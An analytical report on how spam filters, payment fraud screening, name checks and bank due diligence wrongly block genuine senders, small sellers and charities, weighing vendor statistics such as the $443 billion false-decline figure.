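Domain owners have to add SPF and DMARC to their domain's public records, and many haven't. For *Lazy Gatekeepers*, Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023) scanned 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023 and found that 56.5% had an SPF record and 13.6% a DMARC record. Among the million most popular domains, the figures were 60.2% and 22.6%. These figures overstate how many senders lack SPF, because the scan included websites that may never send email. Among the top million domains set up to receive mail, 79.3% had SPF.

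About 211,000 of the SPF records, or 2.9%, contained errors, so having a record is not enough. Some errors were typing mistakes, such as a stray space or "ipv4" where the format requires "ip4". Others came from following bad advice. A receiving server may make no more than ten further lookups while it checks an SPF record, but the hosting company Bluehost recommended a record to its customers that needed 14. Bluehost's record accounted for about 80% of the 85,915 domains that had included an oversized record. A check can still succeed if the server finds a match within the first ten lookups, but a shopkeeper who followed the instructions could end up with an invalid record and not know why some of her mail was failing.

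Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 domain operators a description of the problem and how to fix it, but two weeks later only 3.3% of the errors were gone. The researchers limited themselves to one message a second to avoid being blocklisted.

Their data predate the authentication rules that Gmail and Yahoo introduced in 2024, which led many owners to act, but gaps remain. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports that, of 129 organisations checked in March 2026, 12% had no SPF record, 29% no DMARC record and 39% no DKIM key. The DKIM figure may be too high, because each sender chooses the name under which it publishes its key, and an outside scan can miss it. One sector in one country can't represent small businesses generally, though there is little reason to think that joiners are better at this than shipping companies.

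Senders who authenticate their mail correctly can still fail the receiving server's checks. Hager and Petrlic (2026), in *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, investigated complaints that servers were rejecting properly authenticated mail for no visible reason. Over four months they sent 109,649 identical test emails from six domains to accounts at Microsoft and Google. With a 2,048-bit DKIM key, the usual length today, Microsoft's check returned an error for 8–9% of messages if Amazon hosted the domain's DNS records, and for 0.1–0.2% if Cloudflare did. Mail to Google had no such errors.

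The errors came from the size of the reply that Microsoft's servers received when they looked up the DKIM key. Amazon's replies were slightly longer than Cloudflare's, long enough to cross a limit that Microsoft's system seems to handle badly. A short 1,024-bit key, which is easier to break, produced no errors, while a 4,096-bit key produced errors in 11–13% of messages with either host, so senders who chose the most secure keys had the most errors. A message with a DKIM error may still be delivered if it passes SPF, but SPF tends to fail when someone forwards an email, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list of approved servers.

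### Reputation, content and complaints

Sender reputation is a score that a filter keeps for an address or domain, based on its past behaviour. Authentication identifies whose score to look up. The score depends on how much mail the domain has sent, for how long and with what results, so a retailer that emails thousands of people a day has an extensive record and a joiner who sends 15 emails a week has almost none. Flawless SPF and DKIM records don't help the joiner much, because they only prove that her email comes from a domain with almost no history. The filter has to judge it using data about unfamiliar senders in general.

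Undelivered spam seems to be blocked mostly for reasons other than failed authentication. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam that criminals had relayed through home internet connections. Where an error message gave the cause of failure, the content had triggered a spam rule in 69% of cases, the sender's IP address was on a blocklist in 30%, and the message had failed authentication in only 0.3%. In 36% of attempts, the receiving server ended the connection before the sender had identified itself, when it had little information beyond the IP address. One error message advised the sender to contact his internet provider because part of its network was on a blocklist. An honest customer on that part of the network would get the same message.

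The joiner's email also looks suspicious because it announces new bank details, and the filter can't phone her to check, as the clerk could have.

Filters also rate senders by how recipients treat their messages. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More People See Charities' Emails After Groups Pare Address Lists*, Gmail and Yahoo monitor how many people open an organisation's messages and rate it accordingly. Filters also count how often people report messages as spam. If the international student who felt like reporting every message as junk had done so, that would have lowered the scores of genuine senders as well as scammers. Misfiling also tends to lead to more misfiling, because few people look in the spam folder for an email they aren't expecting, so the sender's messages go unopened and its rating stays low.

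IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes how spam filtering affected OutVoice, a company with four employees. Its emails were landing in spam folders, some with a warning that they might be phishing. Everyone there asked one man, Diao, what they could do. The only remedy he knew of was a Google form, and he compared filling it in to "literally just screaming into the void".

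*Agentic AI* (2026) reports that major providers let much less spam into the inbox than they did in the mid-2000s, but that smaller and independent senders now face often opaque barriers. When filtering relied mainly on blocklists, any mail operator could join the main anti-spam bodies. Filtering now depends on large security systems and industry relationships that small operators don't have.

Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues note in *Not that Simple* that the number of standards documents on email and its security has risen from under 100 to nearly 500 in two decades. That is a lot for someone who runs a mail server for a village or a small firm to keep up with, which is one reason to rent mailboxes from a large provider instead.

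### The Gmail and Yahoo rules

In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced new requirements for bulk senders from February 2024 and quoted a Yahoo director in support. Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, argued that attackers hid among the many bulk senders who configured their systems badly. Google had begun requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, and he reported that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%.

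Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting all mail from the same main domain. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and let people leave marketing lists with one click. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. The consequences differ:

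| What the bulk sender gets wrong | What Gmail may do |
|---|---|
| SPF or DKIM is missing, or neither matches the From address | Delay the mail, reject it or put it in the spam folder |
| There is no DMARC record | Slow delivery and refuse help with delivery problems |
| More than 0.3% of mail draws complaints | Deliver less to the inbox and refuse help with delivery problems |
| There is no one-click unsubscribe, or the sender ignores requests for over 48 hours | Refuse help with delivery problems |

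Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the mail that broke its rules. According to the support notice quoted in TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*, it planned to start rejecting some of this mail in April 2024. In November 2025 it tightened enforcement again, with both temporary and permanent rejections. Validity reports that Microsoft also introduced stricter requirements for bulk senders during 2025.

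The joiner will never send 5,000 emails in a day, so most of these rules don't apply to her. A medium-sized charity can become a bulk sender by accident. If it emails 5,000 supporters with Gmail accounts on the day after an earthquake, Google classes it as a bulk sender permanently. At that volume, five complaints make a rate of 0.1% and fifteen make 0.3%. Some of those complaints may come from former donors who couldn't remember signing up and found the spam button quicker than the unsubscribe link. A newsletter with 300 Gmail readers passes 0.3% with a single complaint, although Google's published penalties for complaints apply only to bulk senders.

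Filters can also block organisations that have no domain of their own. A club with a free Gmail address, for example, may use a newsletter service to reach its members. Its messages then have a gmail.com address in the From line but don't come from Gmail's servers, which Google defines as impersonating Gmail. To avoid this, the club has to buy a domain, set up authentication records and build a reputation as a sender from nothing.

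The rules also leave some senders unsure whether they apply to them. Mailgun, which sends email for businesses, quotes Yahoo's Marcel Becker as saying that any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender, however many messages it sends. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the 2024 requirements.

Google accepts requests for help with delivery problems only from bulk senders that meet all its requirements. A bulk sender whose complaint rate has passed 0.3% must keep it below that level for seven days in a row to qualify again. Google's FAQ lists no equivalent route for small senders such as the joiner, who doesn't send enough mail to qualify, however well she has set up her domain.

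### What Google's figures leave out

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's main evidence that the rules worked. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following best practice. Valimail sells authentication services, and it published the figures around October 2024, so they cover only part of the year.

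If the first two figures describe the same period, unauthenticated mail fell from about 408 billion messages to about 143 billion. Some of the drop must be spam and forgeries that criminals stopped sending or could no longer deliver. Some must be mail from genuine senders who set up SPF and DKIM, as Google says more of them did, and that mail still arrives. The rest would be genuine mail that Gmail refused because the sender didn't know or understand the rules. If that were only 1% of the drop, it would be 2.65 billion messages.

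Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't show how often it blocks genuine mail. Kumaran put the number of unwanted emails that Gmail blocks at nearly 15 billion a day. If one in a thousand of those were genuine, Gmail would be wrongly blocking nearly 15 million messages a day. The real share could be much smaller or larger. To measure it, Google would have to sample blocked messages and establish which ones the recipients would have wanted.

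The counts of unauthenticated mail also leave out genuine messages that pass authentication but still land in the spam folder. According to a Validity report cited by IBM, the number of emails flagged as spam nearly doubled between the first and last quarters of 2024, the year the rules took effect. The increase may reflect stricter filters or more unwanted marketing.

There is better evidence that recipients benefited. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that users complained of 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Complaints are a more useful measure than the number of blocked messages because they count the fraud that got through. Google credited security features it had launched over the past year, so the sender rules can't explain the whole drop, and people's willingness to report scams may also change from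 year to year. Still, a fall of that size would spare many people a loss.

Google has some reason to care about both errors, because users who keep missing important mail may leave. But the homeowner can't complain about an email she doesn't know exists, and the joiner isn't Google's customer. In the threshold formula, Google's share of the harm from a wrongful block is therefore small.

### Charities' appeals

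The most quoted figure for how much charity email goes to spam folders comes from EveryAction, a company that sells fundraising software. It tracked 55 national nonprofits in the United States over several years.

| Year | Average share of email in spam folders |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 12% |
| 2015 | 7% |
| 2016 | 18% |
| 2017 | 24% |

The first two figures appear in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Emails Reach Supporters in 2015* (2016), the third in The NonProfit Times, and the last in MediaPost's *A Fourth Of Nonprofit Emails Ended Up As Spam In 2017*. The rate more than tripled in two years, so it is a weak basis for any general claim. Rates also varied widely between charities. In the 2015 results, as reported in The NonProfit Times' *Study*, about half of one charity's tracked mail went to spam, compared with 0.1% of another's. All 55 charities were asking for money, so that alone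 can't explain the difference.

The estimate of the financial loss is even less reliable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quarter of Nonprofit Emails End Up in Spam Folders, Study Finds* (2018) put the loss at $30,000 for the average nonprofit. MediaPost gives the exact figure, $29,613.59, along with a loss of $1,225.73 for each percentage point of spam per 100,000 email addresses. Multiplying $1,225.73 by 24.16, the percentage of email that went to spam in 2017, gives almost exactly $29,613.59. The $30,000 is therefore an estimate for a charity with 100,000 addresses, and a charity with 2,000 would lose about $600 on the same assumptions. The 2017 edition of the study, which covered 2016, based its estimate on average rates of opening, clicking and donating. If the 2018 edition, which produced the $30,000 figure, did the same, it probably overstates the loss, because filters are more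 likely to divert mail sent to people who rarely open it, and those people rarely give.

Some of the 24% was rightly filtered, but the figures don't show how much. Campaigns & Elections' *Advocacy Groups Ignoring Advice On Email Fundraising* reports EveryAction's own warning that groups were hurting themselves by sending every appeal to their entire list. Someone who signed a petition in 2011 and has ignored every email since may be glad that the next one goes to spam.

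Return Path (2017) found that 76% of nonprofit marketing mail reached the inbox between July 2016 and June 2017. The remainder matches EveryAction's 24%, but the two are only roughly comparable because Return Path's figure includes bounced mail as well as mail in spam folders, and the periods differ.

More recent figures are lower. Nonprofit Marketing Guide's *Nonprofit Email Deliverability Is Pretty Bad* cites Validity's 2023 report, in which more than 16% of nonprofit email went to spam or didn't arrive. Validity later put the figure for all marketing email at one in six, about 17%. Mailgun's 2026 report, summarised in News in the Channel's *Sinch Mailgun Insight*, drew on more than 400 billion emails sent in 2025 and found that nearly 18% missed the inbox. Charities therefore seem to lose about as much mail as other mass senders, and these figures don't support the idea that filters single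 them out.

All of these numbers come from companies that sell email services, which seem more useful the worse the problem looks. The numbers also cover organisations that send email in bulk, so they probably leave out a food bank whose treasurer emails 80 volunteers from her own webmail account. A national charity that loses a sixth of its appeals loses some income, but if the food bank's email asking for a Saturday driver is lost, nobody collects the food.

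### Web visitors who share an address

Websites also use IP addresses to judge visitors, and shared addresses cause more trouble here than in email. The usual address format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and most of the large early allocations went to organisations in North America and Europe. Internet providers elsewhere, and many mobile networks, ran short and put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single address, a technique called carrier-grade network address translation. Subscribers usually don't know about it.

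In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied the effects of carriers sharing one IP address among many users at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. They trained a program to recognise these shared addresses from traffic patterns, such as the variety of devices behind an address, and it classified 98% of test addresses correctly. Cloudflare's customers imposed rate limits, which slow or refuse requests above a certain number, about three times as often on carrier-shared addresses as on others.

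Bot traffic does not explain the limits placed on carrier-shared addresses. Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program), and the median share of bot requests was 4.8% for carrier-shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest. The mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason for the limits is the sharing itself. A website owner who allows each address 100 requests a minute has a single household in mind, but 500 strangers sharing an address on a mobile network can exceed that limit through ordinary use.

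The comparison counts addresses, so it doesn't show how many people the limits affected, but one limit on a shared address can slow hundreds of people at once. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on carriers sharing addresses among customers, and African providers also put more devices behind each address. A website owner in London can therefore unintentionally set a rule that is much harder on Kenyan visitors than on British ones. Cloudflare's own bot scores did not have this bias, which suggests that filters can avoid it by judging the traffic and giving less weight to the address.

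Blocklists can also block people who share an internet address with a spammer. Giotsas and Fayed quote a 2015 warning from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that blacklisting one carrier-shared address as a source of spam could affect a provider's "entire subscriber base". Ramanathan and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly had to solve puzzles to prove he was human before he could use websites, because someone else behind his address had been running a spam campaign. Cloudflare advised people in this position to get a new address by resetting their device or asking their internet provider, which many can't do or can't afford.

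### Calls and texts

Phone companies judge callers in a similar way. Many display a warning such as "Spam Likely" based on how many calls a number makes, how long they last, how often people answer and how many complain. A clinic that rings forty patients in a morning to confirm appointments can look much like a telemarketer by these measures. The caller doesn't see the label and may notice only that fewer people pick up. Like mail providers, phone companies can't tell how many genuine callers they label, since a count of labelled calls doesn't show this.

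American phone companies also authenticate calls, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature and states how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number. This does for phone numbers roughly what DKIM does for domains, and it has the same limit, because a fraudster can legitimately rent a number. An honest small firm may receive a lower rating if it gets its numbers from one company and its phone service from another.

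The large American carriers block texts that a business sends by software from an ordinary ten-digit number unless it has registered who it is and what it will send, normally with a tax number. Sole traders without a tax number can register by a separate route that allows them fewer messages. Singapore keeps a national register of the names that organisations display as the sender of a text, and only organisations with a Singapore registration number can join it. Since 2023, phones there have shown "Likely-SCAM" in place of any name that isn't on the register. A foreign charity that texts people in Singapore under its own name is therefore labelled a probable scam, unless it has a local body that can register.

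## Payment fraud checks and small sellers

Payments go through fraud checks too. Suppose the joiner also sells £60 oak chopping boards on her website, mostly to people buying presents. A first-time customer orders one on her new phone, pays by card and gives her brother's address for delivery. Several companies decide within seconds whether to approve the payment.

### Where a card payment can fail

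1. The seller's website screens the order, usually with software from a payment processor, the company that handles card payments for the shop. The software looks at such things as the device, the email address and whether the delivery address matches the card's.
2. The processor may apply its own rules before it passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.
3. The network adds its own risk score and forwards the request to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer her card.
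4. The issuing bank checks the card details and the balance, compares the payment with the customer's habits, and approves or refuses it. It may first ask her to confirm the payment in her banking app, through a system called 3-D Secure.

A false decline is a genuine payment refused as suspected fraud, and it can happen at any of these steps. Most failed payments have other causes. PYMNTS's *Embracing the New Normal* attributes 68% of refused remote credit card payments to invalid card details, many of them on cards that the bank had replaced. When a bank refuses a payment, the seller often receives only a general code such as "do not honour", so she can't tell whether the bank suspected fraud or the card had expired.

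When a bank wrongly declines a card payment, who loses depends on what the buyer does next. If she pays with another card, the seller keeps the sale and only the bank that declined the payment loses, because it misses its fee. Visa (2019) cites research in which 51% of wrongly declined cardholders did this. If she buys elsewhere, the seller loses the sale to a competitor. If she has no other card, she may go without. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), written with the payments company Checkout.com, estimated that false declines cost sellers $20.3 billion in a year, of which $12.7 billion went to competitors and $7.6 billion was never spent.

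### Why a small seller can do little about it

*False Declines*, a sales article from the fraud-screening company SEON, points out that a new device and an unfamiliar email address are associated with fraud but are also typical of first-time buyers. Most customers of a supermarket's website have bought from it before, but nearly all of the joiner's are new because she sells presents.

The joiner could adjust the screening software, but she has no good way to tell whether a change helped. *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (Mattei and Inhofe, 2024) lists the methods that larger sellers use. They check whether a refused buyer succeeds on a second attempt, count complaints, contact buyers, or deliberately let some suspicious orders through to find out which are fraudulent. The last method is the most informative because it doesn't depend on the buyer doing anything. With 300 orders a year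 and a false decline rate of 2%, the joiner loses about six orders a year. She would need years of data to tell 2% from 3%, and would have to pay for any fraud she let through, so she keeps the processor's default settings.

A small seller has even less influence over the issuing bank, because she isn't its customer. Only the buyer can call the bank to complain. Bigger sellers can send payments through several processors and choose the route that gets the most approvals.

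Surveys disagree about whether smaller sellers have higher false decline rates. Mattei and Inhofe found rates above 3% at 74% of sellers with annual sales under $1 billion, and rates below 3% at 81% of larger sellers. But the smallest sellers they surveyed had annual sales of $100 million. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 sellers that included small businesses, found that estimated rates tended to rise with size, although the largest companies were also the most likely to report rates under 2%.

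Both surveys rely on what sellers know about the orders they turned away. Of the sellers that Mattei and Inhofe interviewed, 53% thought their rate was below 1%, but when the researchers calculated it from the sellers' data, only 34% were. A sole trader who has never checked her rate may honestly report that she has no problem.

### What the headline figures are worth

Companies that sell fraud screening often say that false declines cost $443 billion a year, nearly 70 times as much as fraud. The comparison appears in *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud*, an announcement by one such company, ClearSale, which publicised a forecast for 2021 by the research firm Aite. ClearSale sponsored the research, which drew on an online survey of 100 American sellers with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion (Aite Group, 2019). Neither company's announcement explains how Aite got from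 the survey to $443 billion.

The figure for false declines can't refer to online shopping alone, because it would equal 46% of American online sales in 2021, which Aite-Novarica Group's *Greater collaboration will be key as merchants seek to balance fraud prevention* puts at $960.1 billion. ClearSale's *New Data* reports that in the 2019 survey, 61% of sellers put their false decline rate between 1.1% and 5%, and only 3% put it above 10%.

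More probably, the $443 billion continued an earlier Aite series. Mual (2018), in *Flashback*, quotes Aite figures of $264 billion for 2016 and $331 billion for 2018, which cover payments that American card issuers wrongly refused in shops and online combined. On that reading, the forecast equals about 5% of all American card spending in 2021, based on the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Detailed Data, NPIPS (CY 2021 and 2022)*. But the $6.4 billion it is compared with covers only fraud in remote card payments, according to Digital Transactions' *Facing a Big Jump in U.S. CNP Fraud*. The ratio of 70 would then compare refusals in shops and online with fraud in remote payments alone. It would also count every refused payment as a loss, even if the buyer completed it a minute later with another card.

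Aite's successor firm later estimated the 2021 figure at $11.1 billion, a fortieth of the $443 billion forecast, by multiplying American online sales by an average false decline rate of 1.16%. The estimate may miss some bank refusals, which sellers can't always identify. PNC, an American bank, still presents $443 billion as a current worldwide loss, and Digital Applied's *Ecommerce Fraud & Chargeback Prevention* (2026) attributes that number to a 2021 study by a different firm, Javelin.

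The $213 billion figure comes from SEON, which compares it with $56 billion of fraud in 2025, about a quarter as much, and names no source for either. It is close to the $201 billion that Mattei and Inhofe forecast for the same year. They surveyed 200 large and midsize sellers in the United States and Britain and applied the average rate, 1.51%, to $13.3 trillion of online sales worldwide, including sales between businesses. This assumes that a wholesaler in Shenzhen and a shoe shop in Lagos have the same rate as the sellers surveyed. SEON also cites a finding that 47% of sellers think "up to 5%" of good orders are refused, a range that includes almost none. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* reports the same finding alongside an estimate of $50 billion.

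The highest ratio, 75, comes from Chargebacks911, which helps sellers handle disputed payments. According to Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025), the company's findings draw on its reports about disputes. Buyers can dispute only payments that went through, so dispute records are a poor source for the value of declined payments.

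The often-quoted ratio of 13 comes from dividing $118 billion of refused payments by $9 billion of fraud. Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, sponsored by the screening company Riskified, drew its consumer data mainly from a panel of 3,200 people, 15% of whom had had a payment refused on suspicion of fraud within a year. According to The Fraud Practice's *Card Issuer False Positives Represent $118 Billion in Lost Processing Volume*, nearly 60% of the refusals happened in physical shops. A later Javelin report, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), put the share of consumers affected in 2017 at 6.7%, which seems hard to reconcile with Aite's steeply rising totals.

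TechRound reports that the Oxford Economics research put the loss in the United States at $15 billion. *Boosting Transaction Productivity* (McFarlane, 2021) cites a US estimate of $24.4 billion from the payments consultancy CMSPI.

| Year | Estimate for the US | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $118 billion | Payments that issuers refused, in shops and online | Javelin |
| 2019 | $15 billion | Online sales that sellers lost | Oxford Economics |
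| 2020 | $24.4 billion | Retailers' losses from false declines | McFarlane |
| 2021 | $11.1 billion | Online sales, from sellers' reported rates | Aite-Novarica Group |
| 2021 | $443 billion | Forecast, probably of issuers' refusals in shops and online | Aite Group |

The estimates of lost sales, the relevant ones for sellers, run from about $11 billion to $24 billion, roughly two to four times Aite's figures for remote card fraud in those years. They also come from firms with an interest in the subject, but they are at least consistent with what sellers report.

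False declines may not cost sellers more than fraud does, because a seller who loses a sale keeps the goods and loses only the profit. At a profit margin of 30%, $15 billion of lost sales is $4.5 billion of lost profit, less than the $5.5 billion of remote card fraud that Aite estimated for 2019. False declines could cost more if refused buyers stay away, and 32% of those in Javelin's study said they had stopped shopping with the merchant entirely. Official statistics don't settle the question, because central banks and regulators count fraud but generally not the genuine payments that banks refuse.

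### Evidence from a bank's own records

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) compared a new screening program with the one the Spanish bank BBVA was using, on 1.85 million past card payments. Both caught about 89% of the frauds, but the bank's program wrongly flagged 289,124 genuine payments and the new one 133,254, or 54% fewer.

The bank's program checked each payment using only that payment's details. The new program also used the card's history, including the average amount, the usual time of day and the number of different shops and countries. A payment that looks odd on its own may be normal for that customer. A newly issued card has no history, so people who have just opened an account probably gain least from this improvement.

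Nearly four in five of the payments that the new program flagged were still genuine. All the test payments came from cards with at least one fraud, so fraud was about 170 times as common in the test as in the bank's ordinary traffic. The study is therefore good evidence that better data can reduce false declines without missing more fraud, but it is not good evidence of how often the bank refused payments generally.

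The researchers also estimated the bank's costs, assuming that it refunded missed fraud in full and lost only its fee, 1.75% of the payment, on a false decline. They halved the fee loss because they assumed that half of the buyers would succeed on a second attempt. On a €100 payment, the bank would therefore lose an average of 88 cents from a false decline and €100 from missed fraud. By the threshold formula, the bank does best to refuse any payment with more than about a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent.

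Adjusting the new program to catch more fraud also made it refuse more customers' genuine payments. An earlier setting flagged only 53,592 genuine payments but missed €639,000 of fraud, including some large sums. Giving larger payments more weight cut missed fraud to €72,000 but raised false positives to 133,254. The bank came out ahead, saving €567,000 in fraud and losing €144,000 in fees. But the lost fees imply that it refused about €16.5 million more in genuine purchases. If buyers abandoned a quarter of those, sellers with a 14% profit margin would lose as much as the bank saved on fraud.

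### Who pays for missed fraud

When a bank refunds a fraudulent online card payment, it can often recover the money from the seller. If a criminal uses a stolen card to buy a £60 chopping board from a joiner, the cardholder reports it and her bank reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The joiner loses both the £60 and the board, and usually pays a fee. Mattei and Inhofe estimate that card fraud costs 31.2 cents per $100 of online sales and that sellers bear 24.9 cents of that, or about 80%.

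Sellers therefore have their own reasons to refuse orders, and the right threshold depends on what they sell. If the board costs £35 to make and post and a chargeback fee is £20, a missed fraud costs the joiner £55. Refusing a genuine order loses her £25 in profit, so she should refuse an order only if the chance of fraud is above 31%. A shop that makes £25 on a £500 phone would lose £495 to a fraud, including the fee, so it should refuse orders when the chance is above about 5%. A default setting that suits the phone shop would make the joiner turn away good customers.

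Some buyers dispute payments they did make. In Visa's 2026 survey, sellers put the average cost of resolving such a dispute at $82, about the price of the board, so the joiner would gain nothing by contesting it. If the buyer has confirmed the payment through 3-D Secure, the issuing bank normally bears the loss from fraud. This protects the joiner, but it gives the bank more reason to refuse the payment and adds a step where genuine buyers may give up.

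Bank transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would protect the joiner if she paid a fake timber merchant. It wouldn't protect a large property company that paid someone posing as a joiner.

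The rule raised r, the bank's share of the fraud loss in the threshold formula. Some banks had already refunded victims under a voluntary code, but now a fraudulent £6,000 transfer typically costs the sending bank £3,000. If holding such a payment costs the bank £10 in staff time and always exposes any fraud, holding is worthwhile for the bank whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.3%. A change in the law that October also lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must tell the payer and cover any resulting interest or charges, but it owes neither duty to the joiner waiting for the money.

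The receiving bank also has a new incentive to check incoming payments. A recently opened account that takes in large sums from first-time payers resembles the accounts criminals use to collect stolen money. The joiner's account fits this description in the month after she changes banks. The bank may freeze the money while it asks questions, or close the account, as banks have done to some charities.

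The rule helps fraud victims, who used to depend on their bank's goodwill. Its effect on genuine payees is harder to judge, because British banks don't routinely publish how many of the payments they hold turn out to be genuine or how long payees wait.

### When the name doesn't match

Checking the payee's name can stop some fraud before the money is sent. When a customer enters a payee's name and account number, her bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. British banks began offering this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Since 9 October 2025, an EU regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer such a check free for euro transfers. The payer learns that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that the bank couldn't check. For a near match, she sees the name on the account.

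The check catches a criminal who asks for payment in the joiner's name but gives his own account number. It doesn't catch one who has opened an account in a similar name, or who has a ready explanation for the difference, such as a move to a new company.

Genuine payees fail the check for ordinary reasons. The joiner invoices as Hillside Joinery, but her account is in her own name. Other people have accounts in a maiden name, or have names that banks transcribe differently from another alphabet, and a village club's money may sit in its treasurer's account. Under the EU regulation, the check accepts either the legal or the commercial name for a company but uses the first name and surname for an individual, which puts sole traders at a disadvantage.

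A payer may go ahead despite a mismatch warning, but then generally can't hold the bank responsible if the money reaches the wrong person, so a cautious clerk will stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 payments to new payees include ten frauds, eight of which produce a mismatch, and that 3% of the genuine payees also fail to match. Clerks would see about 308 warnings, about 300 of them for genuine payees. The value of the check depends on the share of mismatches that involve genuine payees, and banks would have to follow up on warnings to measure it.

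The joiner can solve most of the problem herself at no cost by printing the account holder's name on her invoices exactly as the bank records it. Few small traders will think of this until a customer tells them about a mismatch, and a customer who suspects fraud may not tell them.

### Invoices and supplier checks

Invoice fraud of the kind that caught the kitchen builder's customer is hard to spot because the debt is real. The amount, job and date are correct, so the clerk can find nothing wrong with the invoice itself. The criminal may also set the hijacked mailbox to hide replies, so its owner doesn't see the customer's questions.

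The standard defence is still to phone a number already on file. If the property company's clerk had done that, the joiner would have received her £6,000 on time. British law may entitle her to interest on a late payment at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, plus a fixed £70 for a debt of that size. With a base rate of 4%, five weeks' interest comes to about £69. To collect the money, she has to bill a customer she hopes will hire her again.

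Large customers also check a new supplier before the first order. They may ask for a company registration number, a tax number, a bank letter, proof of insurance and references from other customers. A sole trader has no company number, and one who has just started has no references either. Some customers send a security questionnaire of dozens or hundreds of questions about passwords, backups and staff training, written with software companies in mind. Some ask for a certificate such as Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials, which costs the smallest firms about £320 plus tax.

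These costs are much the same whatever the size of the contract. If the joiner spends eight hours on the forms, at £40 an hour, and buys the certificate, it costs her £640. That is 0.6% of a £100,000 contract and 21% of a £3,000 one. The certificate lasts a year and can serve for several customers, but each customer tends to have its own questionnaire. A larger firm gives the work to an employee who has answered the same questions before, while the joiner may decide not to bid.

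Customers have good reason to ask some of these questions, since a supplier with a weak password can let a criminal into the exchange of invoices. But a questionnaire records what the supplier says about herself. It doesn't show whether a later email with new bank details is genuine, so the customer still has to make the phone call.

Measurement is weakest here. British banks report what businesses lose to diverted invoices, but nobody appears to keep a comparable count of genuine changes of bank details that customers ignored, invoices they paid late because of a check, or small suppliers who gave up on the forms. The joiner's five-week wait would not appear in fraud statistics because no crime took place.

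## Bank checks and charities

Banks also check their own customers, and a failed check can stop every payment the customer makes or receives. Suppose the treasurer of the food bank described earlier steps down, and the trustees, the unpaid board legally responsible for the charity, replace her with a retired teacher. The bank has to verify his identity before he can pay the food bank's rent.

### What a bank must know about a customer

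British banks do this under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, and most other countries have similar laws. The process, known as customer due diligence, has four main parts:

- The bank identifies the customer and verifies the details against documents or another independent source.
- It finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Banks call these people beneficial owners.
- It establishes what the account is for and what sort of payments to expect.
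- It monitors the payments afterwards and asks again when something changes.

Banks check customers in more detail if they seem riskier, for instance because of links with certain countries, and these checks may cover where the money comes from. If a bank can't complete its checks, the regulations forbid it to open the account and require it to end any existing relationship. A charity can therefore lose its account over a missing document even if nobody at the bank suspects it of wrongdoing.

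These rules suit a company with two directors who own all the shares. A charity has no owners, and its trustees may change every year. Banks often ask every trustee for identification, including those who can't sign for payments, according to the *2026 Charity Banking Report* (2026) from the Charity Finance Group, a membership body for people who manage charities' money.

Bank forms also cause problems for charities. CFG's *Charity Banking Challenges 2024* (2024) asks banks to stop using "directors" and "profit" on forms for organisations that have trustees and a surplus. It also warns that "beneficial owners" is easily confused with "beneficiaries", charities' word for the people they help. In the 2024 survey, 26% of respondents said a bank had asked for documents that didn't exist or that they couldn't obtain, such as a "certificate of registration". A Brownie leader wrote in the 2026 survey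 that her bank had insisted her unit was a company and threatened to close the account.

Small charities may also lack a registration number. In England and Wales, a charity with an income of £5,000 or less generally doesn't have to register, but some banks accept only a registration number as proof that an organisation is a charity. CFG describes one such charity whose bank put it on an account costing £5 a month. The bank refunded five months' charges after CFG sent it the charity's constitution. New charities can get stuck because they need an account to register and a registration number to open one.

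### Why refusing can be cheaper than checking

Suppose the food bank keeps £3,000 in its account and the bank earns 2% on it, or £60 a year. Checking eight trustees takes five hours of staff time at £40 an hour, or £200. The bank would take more than three years to recover that cost, even if it had no suspicions about the charity. A hospital charity with £2 million would earn the bank £40,000 a year, so the bank could afford a check ten times as expensive. These figures are invented, but the cost of a check does not shrink in proportion to the balance.

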